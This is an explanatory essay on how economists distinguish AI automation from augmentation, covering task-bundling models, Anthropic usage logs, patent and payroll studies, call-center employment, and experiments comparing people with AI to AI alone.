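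Tasks can also depend on each other because one done badly spoils the rest. A cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe hasn't made an acceptable meal (Imas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*). Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed amount of time and whose output quality equals the quality of each task multiplied together.

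Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each equals the hours the worker gives it, and output is the product of the three qualities. With nine hours, she spends three on each task and produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine takes over one task at quality 2, she can give 4.5 hours to each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5, even though the machine does its task worse than she did. If an equally good machine also took over a second task, output would fall to 2 × 2 × 9 = 36, so the firm automates only one.

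Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism and show that it can raise workers' income, because automation makes the tasks left to people more valuable. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that such a change can look like augmentation at the level of an occupation even though it starts with automation of a task. The effect on workers also depends on demand. In the example, two workers can now do what three did, so a firm could dismiss the third if customers want no more than before.

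*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives a different reason why tasks are grouped together. Doing one task makes people better at related ones. Workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do in order to stay in practice, so automating the first few tasks in a group changes output little. Automating the rest changes it more, because the firm no longer needs people to stay in practice.

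#### Why a machine may get a step that a person does better

In the examples so far, the firm can consider a machine for each task separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work done in a fixed order, where each step's output feeds the next. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the middle three steps as a chain, with the data scientist checking only the draft. Demirer and colleagues call the fetching and analysis automated and the drafting augmented, because a person checks the draft.

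The saving comes from checking the whole chain of steps once. Suppose that each check takes the data scientist 18 minutes, and that after a failure the AI starts again and the data scientist checks again. If AI does the analysis and the draft and succeeds 90% of the time, the expected checking time is 18/0.9, or 20 minutes. Fetching the data takes the data scientist 10 minutes by hand. AI also succeeds at that 90% of the time, but as a separate job it would need its own check, which again takes 20 minutes on average, so the step should stay with the person if taken alone. Adding it to the chain, however, only lowers the chain's success rate to 81% and raises expected checking time to about 22 minutes. Automating the fetch as part of the chain therefore saves the firm nearly 8 minutes.

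The gain disappears if AI is unreliable. If it fetched the right data only half the time, adding the step would take 20 extra minutes instead of 2. The order of activities matters too. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where research, slides and examples are all prepared together beforehand, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with talking to the student. AI can do the lecturer's preparation steps in a row, but a tutor would have to keep stopping to check its work.

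To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of occupational tasks with data on how people use Claude. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. AI was also more likely to do a step than a similar step elsewhere if it did the neighboring steps too, and it did less of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. These are correlations, and a language model supplied the order of tasks in each occupation. The same patterns appeared in business processes whose order came from practitioners, which makes it less likely that the language model's ordering produced them.

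In this model, the data scientist's work counts as "augmented" when AI writes the whole report and she approves it, which many people would call automation with supervision. We also can't infer much about her pay from this label. Firms may eventually change the job so that a less skilled person can check the report, or they may give her a broader job because each part now takes less skill. Demirer and colleagues find that better AI could move the boundaries of jobs either way.

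Changing which tasks belong to which job can hurt even people whose tasks have not been automated. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can cause such changes without automating anything, by making it easier to switch between tasks without losing track of them. He also finds that a firm may keep an expert's job intact while it eliminates the less expert job that used to include an automated task. If software reviewed documents for a law firm, for example, the lawyer could keep a full set of duties while the paralegal lost her job.

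### Two apps that do much the same thing

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference between Empowerment Companion, an assistant for custodial workers, and Amazon's Flex to "intention rather than technology", and call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker. A start-up developed it with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities.

By the task test, Empowerment Companion helps a cleaner remove a grease stain and also takes over some of a supervisor's work, since the supervisor no longer has to explain the method or inspect the floor. Acemoglu and colleagues list savings in training and managers' time among its attractions for employers. The tool could also affect cleaners much as the imaginary Automator affects mechanics, by putting know-how into software so that experience counts for less. That may be very good for someone employers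 would otherwise turn away.

The two apps differ mostly in how an employer runs them. The employer decides whether a camera check that finds a dirty floor leads to advice or a warning, whether workers may ignore suggestions, and whether managers see the recordings. An employer could change all of this in an afternoon without buying new software. Nobody has measured how either approach affects cleaners' or drivers' wages, so the comparison rests only on how the apps are designed and used. It still shows why a buyer's good intentions are a poor reason to label a tool permanently as augmentation.

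### Whose work, and for how long?

Whether a technology automates or augments work can also change as it improves. Map software opened taxi driving to newcomers because a car still needed a driver. Companies such as Waymo now run cars without drivers, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this could end the occupation for the people map software helped. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find a related pattern in a model where workers choose whether to do a task themselves or delegate it. In many of the cases they study, inequality falls and then rises as the tool improves. One possible reason is that a mediocre tool helps only the weakest workers, while an excellent one leaves everyone's pay depending on other tasks, where the gaps between workers may be wider.

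The distinction between automation and augmentation therefore still works if one names the tool, the group of workers and the period. For example, by 2018 ride-hailing apps had let many more Americans drive for pay, while earnings in the occupation had fallen relative to others. Researchers can check both claims with data. Calling the apps "automation" or "augmentation" doesn't specify whether one means new or existing drivers, and the answer for both groups may change once the cars drive themselves.

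## How do economists measure which one a deployment does?

Economists rely mainly on three kinds of records to find out whether an AI deployment automates or augments work. Conversation logs show how people divide a task between themselves and the software. Patents show what inventors designed a technology to do, and census lists of job titles show where new kinds of work appeared afterwards. Payrolls show how many people employers hire and keep. Logs come closest to the task test, patents to the intention test and payrolls to the demand test, so they can give different answers.

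### Usage logs

The most detailed public logs are those behind the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For most editions Anthropic has sampled about a million conversations from a single week. Claude itself reads the transcripts, and the researchers see only totals. It matches each conversation to a task in the US government's database of occupations and then picks one of five types of interaction, which Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) define in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*:

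| Type | What the user does | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | Translate this document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Edit this email, then make it more casual | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Develop a sales plan over several drafts | Augmentation |
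| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Explain how depreciation works | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Check my reasoning in this memo | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. Asking an AI for three changes to an email is automation, but it becomes augmentation if the user contributes her own ideas along the way. A transcript doesn't always show whether the user or the AI did the thinking.

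Results for Claude's chat application have moved back and forth:

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The remaining conversations fit none of the five types. Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, put augmentation at 57%, which probably differs slightly from the table because of how the report treated those conversations. By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

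The August result, published in September 2025, put automation ahead of augmentation for the first time, but Anthropic had switched to a newer model to classify the conversations. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Augmentation would still have been ahead on that count, unless the older model also left many more conversations unclassified. Automation had risen since January by either count, and in a wide range of occupations. Its four-point drop between August and November is harder to trust, because it is the same size as the difference between the two models and Anthropic changed the classifying model again in between. Anthropic (2026) suggests that new features, such as letting Claude create files and remember earlier conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more.

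These percentages also include many conversations that have nothing to do with jobs. In November 2025, only 46% of conversations were for work, while 19% were for coursework and 35% personal. A student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis adds to the augmentation share, although nobody's paid work has changed. Each conversation also counts equally, whether it produces a recipe or a week's worth of analysis.

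#### Work that leaves the chat window

The chat series also excludes work that moves to other products. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from collaborative use in the chat application to more automated use elsewhere, much of it through Claude Code, the company's programming agent. If a programmer used to work through a bug with Claude in chat and now hands it to Claude Code, her work has become more automated, but the only change in the chat series is one fewer augmented conversation.

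In a separate analysis of 500,000 interactions, Anthropic classed 79% of conversations with Claude Code as automation, compared with 49% of those in its chat application.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic left the overall split between automation and augmentation out of the main text and focused on a related measure, which rates from 1 to 5 how much a user leaves Claude to decide. This differs from automation because a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide, while a request to build a website leaves it a lot. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude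 Code.

#### Business traffic

In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 77% of a sample of companies' traffic through Claude's programming interface (API) as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was the more common pattern for 97% of tasks in the API, compared with 47% in chat. One would expect this when a program sends Claude an invoice and passes the answer to the next system without a person in between.

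Some of the gap, though, comes from the unit Anthropic counts. In chat, it classifies whole conversations. API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so Anthropic classifies each request and its answer separately. Suppose a lawyer revises a contract with Claude over ten rounds. In chat, this is one augmented conversation. If she works in a drafting program her firm built on the API, it becomes ten separate exchanges, many of which will look like plain instructions. The sample also leaves out companies that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, as Anthropic explains in a footnote.

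Automation in the logs includes attempts that fail. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at 49% of API tasks and 67% of chat tasks in November 2025. A company whose software gives a usable answer half the time may still need somebody to do the task.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply. Anthropic gives no cause in its report. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, but this seems to be its own reading. Two other details in Anthropic's report suggest an explanation. Augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so most of the lost automation must have gone to exchanges that fit none of the five types. Claude Code also came to supply a large share of the sampled traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as distinct tasks. A request in which the agent reads a test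 result and decides what to open next is hard to classify in a scheme designed for conversations with people. If this is what happened, the automated share fell because of how the agent divided its work, and companies may have been delegating as much as before.

API data feed into forecasts about jobs through exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is seen doing. Anthropic gives customer service representatives a high score because automated replies about payments and billing are common in the API data.

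#### Logs from OpenAI and Microsoft

Other developers divide conversations differently, which makes their figures hard to compare with Anthropic's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists working with OpenAI, sorted messages by whether the user was asking for information or advice, wanted something done, or was just expressing themselves. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Among messages about work, doing rose to 56%. Delegation was therefore more common at work than elsewhere, at least in ChatGPT, so a figure that includes private use will probably understate how common it is at work.

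Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. They recorded the activity the user was trying to carry out separately from the activity the chatbot performed, a distinction that Anthropic's five types lack. In 40% of conversations, the two had nothing in common. For example, when an office worker asks how to print a document, she is operating office equipment, while the chatbot is doing the work of a trainer or a help desk. Anthropic would class this as learning, and so as augmentation, which is a fair description for the office worker, but the help desk may get fewer calls.

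### Patents and job titles

Chatbot logs go back only a few years, too short a period to show new occupations emerging. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) starts in 1940 and compares the text of American patents with two descriptions of each occupation. Government descriptions of what workers do represent the occupation's tasks. The Census Bureau's index of job titles, which lists the specialties within each occupation, represents its outputs, the goods and services it provides. A patent that resembles the tasks counts as automation, since the invention does something that workers do. A patent that resembles the outputs counts as augmentation, on the theory that it makes the occupation's services more valuable or more varied. For electricians, a robot that pulls cable would match the tasks, and a new kind of lighting control would match the outputs.

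To compare texts, the researchers turned each one into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but suppose each had only two, one for how much a text concerns wiring and one for how much it concerns paperwork. A patent for the cable robot might be (3, 1), an electrician's task (2, 1) and a filing clerk's task (0, 2). The robot's similarity to the electrician's task is 7 / (3.16 × 2.24), or 0.99, and to the clerk's 2 / (3.16 × 2), or 0.32. The researchers kept the 15% of pairs with the highest similarity and counted how many patents of each kind were linked to an occupation in each period.

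They measured new work separately, by comparing successive editions of the census index, which clerks use to sort the job titles people write on their forms. The 1970 edition added engineers for computer applications, for example, and the 2010 edition added wind turbine technicians. This comparison produced the estimate that about 60% of workers in 2018 held jobs unknown in 1940. The estimate is rough because the census doesn't publish head counts for individual titles, and the researchers had to infer employment from the share of titles in each occupation that were new. A title may also enter the index long after the work began, or be a new name for old work.

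Occupations that received more augmentation patents gained more new job titles, and demand for their workers grew, while in occupations with more automation patents, new titles appeared more slowly and demand fell. The harm from automation patents has grown since about 1980, but the benefit from augmentation patents has not. The two kinds of patent tend to arrive in the same occupations, so a single estimate of technology's effect on an occupation will often hide two large, opposing effects.

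#### Applying the method to AI

David Marguerit (2025), in *Augmenting or Automating Labor?*, applied the same distinction to AI in the United States between 2015 and 2022. AI that automated tasks reduced new work, employment and wages in low-skilled occupations, while AI that augmented outputs increased new work and wages in high-skilled ones. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of this period, so these results describe older systems, such as image recognition and prediction software.

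Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used similar text matching but looked at AI that companies actually used between 2010 and 2023. Employers wanted fewer workers in an occupation if AI could do more of its tasks on average. Among occupations with the same average exposure, they wanted more workers in those where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, as Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism would predict. Total employment barely changed, because companies that used AI became more productive and grew.

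The main weakness of the patent method is that it measures only an invention's intended purpose. An inventor may patent a machine that nobody buys, and AI developers can release a model without patenting much of it. Similar words can also describe quite different uses. CheXpert would count as automation, however radiologists use it, because its description closely matches the task of reading a chest scan. And because a new job title may take a decade to reach the census index, the method will be slow to pick up any new work that language models create. It is better suited to explaining the last eighty years than to judging a recent deployment.

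### Payrolls

Payroll data arrive much faster. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age group, starting before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to that of workers the same age in less exposed ones. The estimate in the August version was 13%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed little, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than by paying them less.

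A relative fall of 16% means that employment in the exposed group is 16% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group. If a company had 100 young workers in each group in late 2022, and the less exposed group has since grown to 110, the exposed group would now have about 92 (110 × 0.84). That is a loss of 8 jobs, not 16. The other 10 jobs in the gap are growth that the exposed group missed out on.

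The comparison is within the same company and month, so a bad year that affects all of a company's staff equally cannot explain the result. A shock that hits young programmers harder than the company's other young workers still could. For example, technology companies hired many junior programmers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. The researchers found a similar pattern after excluding technology firms and jobs people can do from home, which makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

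Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used Anthropic's logs to separate automation from augmentation, and ADP payroll data to track employment. They found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but not in occupations where they mostly used it for augmentation. This is the most direct evidence that the distinction in the logs is related to employment. But any problem with the labels also affects the payroll study's results. The logs record how Claude's users in general handle an occupation's tasks, and a given employer in the ADP data may use AI quite differently or not at all.

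#### Does the fall hold up?

One reason for doubt is that the decline began around late 2022, when very few companies used AI. Appel and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of American firms reported using it to produce goods or services in the fall of 2023, and 9.7% in August 2025. The survey probably understates use, since 40% of employees said they used AI at work, perhaps often without their employer counting it. Still, it is hard to see how a technology so few firms had adopted could have changed hiring nationwide within months.

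Danish data also point the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots did no better or worse on either measure than those who did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than a couple of percent. The study followed people who already had jobs, so it is less suited to detecting a fall in entry-level hiring. Denmark may also differ from the United States.

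Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, support the American result with different data, the work histories of 62 million people at 285,000 companies. After companies adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell compared with non-adopters, while their senior employment kept growing. The fall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

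*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two Anthropic economists, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it did find tentative signs that young people were being hired less often into exposed occupations. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who never gets a programming job may work in a shop or stay in education and so not count as an unemployed programmer. They also fit the reduced hiring that companies described in Anthropic's interviews.

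Entry-level hiring seems to have slowed in American occupations exposed to AI, and the slowdown looks more like automation than augmentation. It is much less certain how much of it AI caused. A fall in young people's employment also doesn't show whether the companies got more done, so economists need trials that measure output.

### Delegating a task is not displacing a worker

Using logs to predict job losses assumes that a worker who hands a task to AI becomes less necessary. Anthropic tested part of this assumption in June 2026 by linking people's answers to its survey with records of how they used Claude. It drew up to 20 sessions per person from a few weeks in May and June and left out anyone with fewer than five, which gave a final sample of about 9,700 people. It then calculated the share of sessions that were directive or feedback loops.

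In the survey, people who delegated more to AI were more likely to expect it to have a positive effect on each of six aspects of their work over the next year: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The difference was largest for pay and finding a new job. They were also more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable. They believed that AI could do a larger share of their work, so low expectations of the technology don't explain their optimism.

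The result barely changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, a rough indicator of enthusiasm, so it probably isn't explained just by enthusiasts both delegating more and expecting better things. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to give Claude a directive task, according to PPC Land. Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would automate more.

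The respondents were also an unusual group. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American employment, and only 12% were women. All were active Claude users, so someone who lost a job to automation and stopped using Claude would not be in the sample.

Even if the optimists are right about themselves, their gains may come at other people's expense. One in ten respondents thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. A senior programmer who gives Claude the work she used to give a trainee may well be right to expect higher pay, but the survey doesn't include the trainee her company never hired. The advantage also may not last once everyone has the same tool, as with the electric wire stripper.

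Individuals who delegate heavily tend to be more optimistic, but the pattern reverses across countries. Anthropic had previously found that people in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, even for a similar mix of tasks, and in the survey respondents there worried more about job losses. Neither pattern shows how delegation affects employment, but together they are a good reason not to read an automation share as a forecast of lost jobs.

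The most important distinction may be who decides to delegate, but the label "directive" applies whether the decision is the worker's or the company's. The survey covers people who chose to hand over parts of their own work and kept the time they saved, or at least the credit. It does not cover the API, which a company can use to hand over its employees' tasks without asking them.

### Scoring one company on all three

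Anthropic's use of Claude is a useful test case because the company has rebuilt much of its work around AI agents and published some of the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Employees produced more code each, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and individual output rose as employees adopted new AI tools.

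| Record | What it would show at Anthropic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Agents do much of the work, often with little supervision | Automation |
| Patents and job titles | Coding agents match programmers' tasks; some new work has no title yet | Mostly automation, with augmentation undercounted |
| Payrolls | Junior technical jobs are a smaller share of hiring | Automation for juniors, unclear for everyone else |

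Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so they cannot be checking all of it, and economists classifying this work from logs would count much of it as delegation.

The second row is a thought experiment that applies the patent method to a coding agent. The agent's description would share a lot of vocabulary with a programmer's tasks, such as writing and testing code. It would probably also match some of the occupation's outputs, since both produce software. The method would miss what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", in which employees build tools to track and monitor their agents. In the task model this counts as a new task for people, but it will not appear in a count of job titles unless it becomes somebody's main job and the census index lists it.

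Payrolls come closest to measuring what matters for workers, but here they give only part of the answer. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of hiring, and that hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy and less on technical knowledge. Demand has therefore shifted away from people whose main qualification is that they can write code. But a smaller share can still mean more jobs. If, hypothetically, junior technical positions fell from 20% of 500 hires to 12% of 1,000, the number of juniors hired would rise from 100 to 120. The agents helped the company grow, but whether they raised or lowered junior hiring overall depends on how many juniors Anthropic would have hired without them, and none of the three kinds of record can show that for a single company.

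## Does augmentation create more value than automation?

Logs and payrolls show who does the work, but not how much the work is worth. Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation is worth more than automation, using a thought experiment about Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend said to have built statues that could walk and talk. He imagines that 3,500 years ago Daedalus and a team of engineers automated every job in Greece, so that machines herded the sheep, made the pots, wove the tunics, repaired the carts and burned incense over the sick. The Greeks could have stopped working, but they would still have been much poorer and sicker than people are today, because they would have had only the goods and treatments that already existed. Brynjolfsson concludes that automating labor "ultimately unlocks less value than augmenting it to create something new".

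### Cheap pots and new goods

The thought experiment is convincing about goods. A household with forty pots has little use for another, even a free one, and incense doesn't cure disease, however cheap it is. But the argument depends on people running out of uses for what they already have. The earlier wage examples assumed that buyers spend the same amount on a task whatever it costs. Under that assumption, ever cheaper pots would make the Greeks better off without limit, which is implausible.

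The comparison is a little unfair to automation, though, because it sets a single team of engineers against everything people have invented in 35 centuries. The Greeks in the story also never use their free time to invent anything, although some of them surely would have.

A bigger problem is the step from new goods to augmentation. Whether a good is new and whether a person helps to make it are separate questions:

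| | A good that already existed | A new good |
|---|---|---|
| A machine does the task alone | Daedalus's machines weave tunics | Machines etch millions of transistors onto a chip |
| A person does the task with a machine | A mechanic repairs an aircraft with the AMT Assistant | A mechanic maintains spacecraft with AMT Liftoff |

The thought experiment compares the top left of this table with the bottom right, so it can't show whether the extra value comes from the new good or from the person. Brynjolfsson himself uses making chips as an example of something machines do extremely well. Engineers design chips and technicians maintain the machines, but people have never done the etching.

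AI can now produce new things in much the same way. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports on a proof in Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. OpenAI's AI produced the proof, and physicists appointed by the company affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is new knowledge, not a cheaper version of something mathematicians already produced. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what physicists think it means, and to understand the result, but that is a job for a few specialists after the machine has finished.

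Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Most research can't be checked this way. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested AI on AI research, and the early results indicated that AI could not yet automate it. So the mathematics example shows that new things don't always need augmentation, but it doesn't show that AI working alone will produce most of the new things people want.

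Historical evidence supports Brynjolfsson's argument that augmentation creates more value. Bulldozers made their drivers more valuable, and jet engines made each pilot so productive that flying became cheap and airlines hired more pilots. The new job titles that have appeared since 1940 also support his argument. Until recently, though, a new good almost always needed people to make it because machines could not take on unfamiliar work, so the historical record can't show what happens when machines can do that work.

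### People with AI and people without it

Brynjolfsson also argues that people and machines together can do far more than people can alone. The best-known evidence for this comes from his later study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small businesses by text chat. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave them an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

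The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gains went mostly to beginners and weaker agents, who improved by 34% in the 2023 version of the paper. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

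*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The experiment gave randomly chosen chat agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Random assignment is a stronger design than a gradual rollout. Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings, and the weakest agents again gained most. However, the assistant had no significant effect on how often customers came back for more help, which is a better sign of whether the agent had solved the problem. Customers seem to have liked the service more without getting better solutions.

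The assistant in the first study helped weak agents because its developers had trained it on past chats, including those of the best agents. It learned what good agents wrote and suggested it to everyone else. By the task test this is augmentation, since a person still answers each customer. But it also transfers the best agents' knowledge to software they don't own, which Brynjolfsson warned about in *The Turing Trap*.

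### The same occupation five years later

A company that has collected the best answers to common questions may eventually want to send them without a human agent. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 human agents. A year later it was recruiting people again, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality. The big call center operators also plan to automate support, and TaskUs's chief executive has said that AI agents could lower its cost by 25% to 50%.

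Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) estimates that the world's call centers employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount did not fall year over year in any quarter between 2009 and 2024, but it has now fallen for eight quarters in a row. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. Of the call center workers there who moved to other jobs, only 10.8% reached better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

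The outlook is better in the Philippines, where most of the agents in the original study worked. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry, which includes more than call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, though entry-level opportunities were a concern. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes rapid growth in overseas call center jobs and quotes an economist who thinks AI is driving it. This could fit with the global decline if American companies are cutting staff at home faster than they are hiring abroad. AI may be helping them hire abroad, since the assistant in the original study improved the English of agents overseas.

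A fall in headcount alone does not show that AI agents replaced anyone. If customers ask the same number of questions and each human agent resolves 15% more per hour, a company needs 13% fewer human agents (1/1.15 = 0.87), more than twice the decline Revelio Labs found. An assistant that only suggests replies could therefore explain the whole decline, provided most call centers adopted one and customers did not ask many more questions. Benioff describes replacement, but the global figure is equally consistent with augmentation.

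*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) argued before ChatGPT that companies cannot keep automation and augmentation apart for long, because each leads to the other over time. In customer support, augmentation can lead to automation because each time an agent accepts, edits or rejects a suggested reply, she creates a record of what a good reply looks like, and a developer can use such records to build a system that needs her less. For routine questions about bills and passwords, augmentation looks like a stage on the way to automation. It is too early to say whether the same is true for the whole occupation, since about 95% of the jobs at the peak still exist. The remaining agents may also end up with the harder questions, which would make their job more skilled.

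### People with AI and AI alone

The studies at the software company and Alibaba compared people who had AI with people who did not. That comparison shows a firm whether to give workers the tool, but to decide whether to keep the workers, the firm also needs to know how well the AI would do by itself.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between scores) better than people alone. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

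The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations also did worse on decisions, such as spotting a fake review, than on creating things, such as text or images. But only about a tenth of the results concerned creating things, and the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested AI that did little except classify.

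#### Why a good adviser may not help

Giving experts AI predictions does not always improve their decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without predictions from the CheXpert software, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not.

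The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions with those a perfect statistician would have made from the same information, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the software's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same image.

The second mistake can be large. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient is as likely as not to have pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray and raises the chance to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The software's estimate is also 80%. If the two estimates were independent, she could multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the software's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and the chance is still 80%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct such mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a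 radiologist or to the software, and only rarely to both.

People working with a strong AI model can still do worse than the model alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then one of the strongest AI models. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which is no real difference. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it.

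Combining people and AI can still work if nobody has to decide whom to trust. Autor and Manyika cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, which used 2,133 written medical cases. A statistical rule merged the diagnoses of doctors and five language models into one ranked list. The mixed groups beat doctors alone and models alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that people add information, but weaker evidence for augmentation in a hospital, where one doctor usually looks at the software's answer and makes up her own mind.

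#### A formula for when to remove the person

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, work out when AI alone beats a person who takes its advice. AI alone is more accurate if:

AI's odds of being right ÷ person's odds of being right > share of wrong advice she ignores ÷ share of right advice she ignores

The right-hand side measures how well she can tell good advice from bad. It counts wrong advice only when her own answer was right, and right advice only when her own answer was wrong, because otherwise the advice doesn't affect whether she ends up right.

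Suppose she is right 80% of the time alone, which is odds of 4. She ignores 80% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice, so the right-hand side is 2.7. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, the results are as follows:

| AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 91% |
| 95% | 80% | 92.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 93.7% |

When the AI is less accurate than the worker, the two together are more accurate than either alone. This advantage disappears once the AI is right a little more than 91% of the time. The worker's accuracy with the AI keeps rising after that, so a study comparing her with unaided colleagues would show growing benefits from augmentation, even though the firm would do better using the AI alone. If the AI were right 99% of the time, she would have to accept at least 96% of its correct advice to improve on its accuracy,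 even if she caught every mistake.

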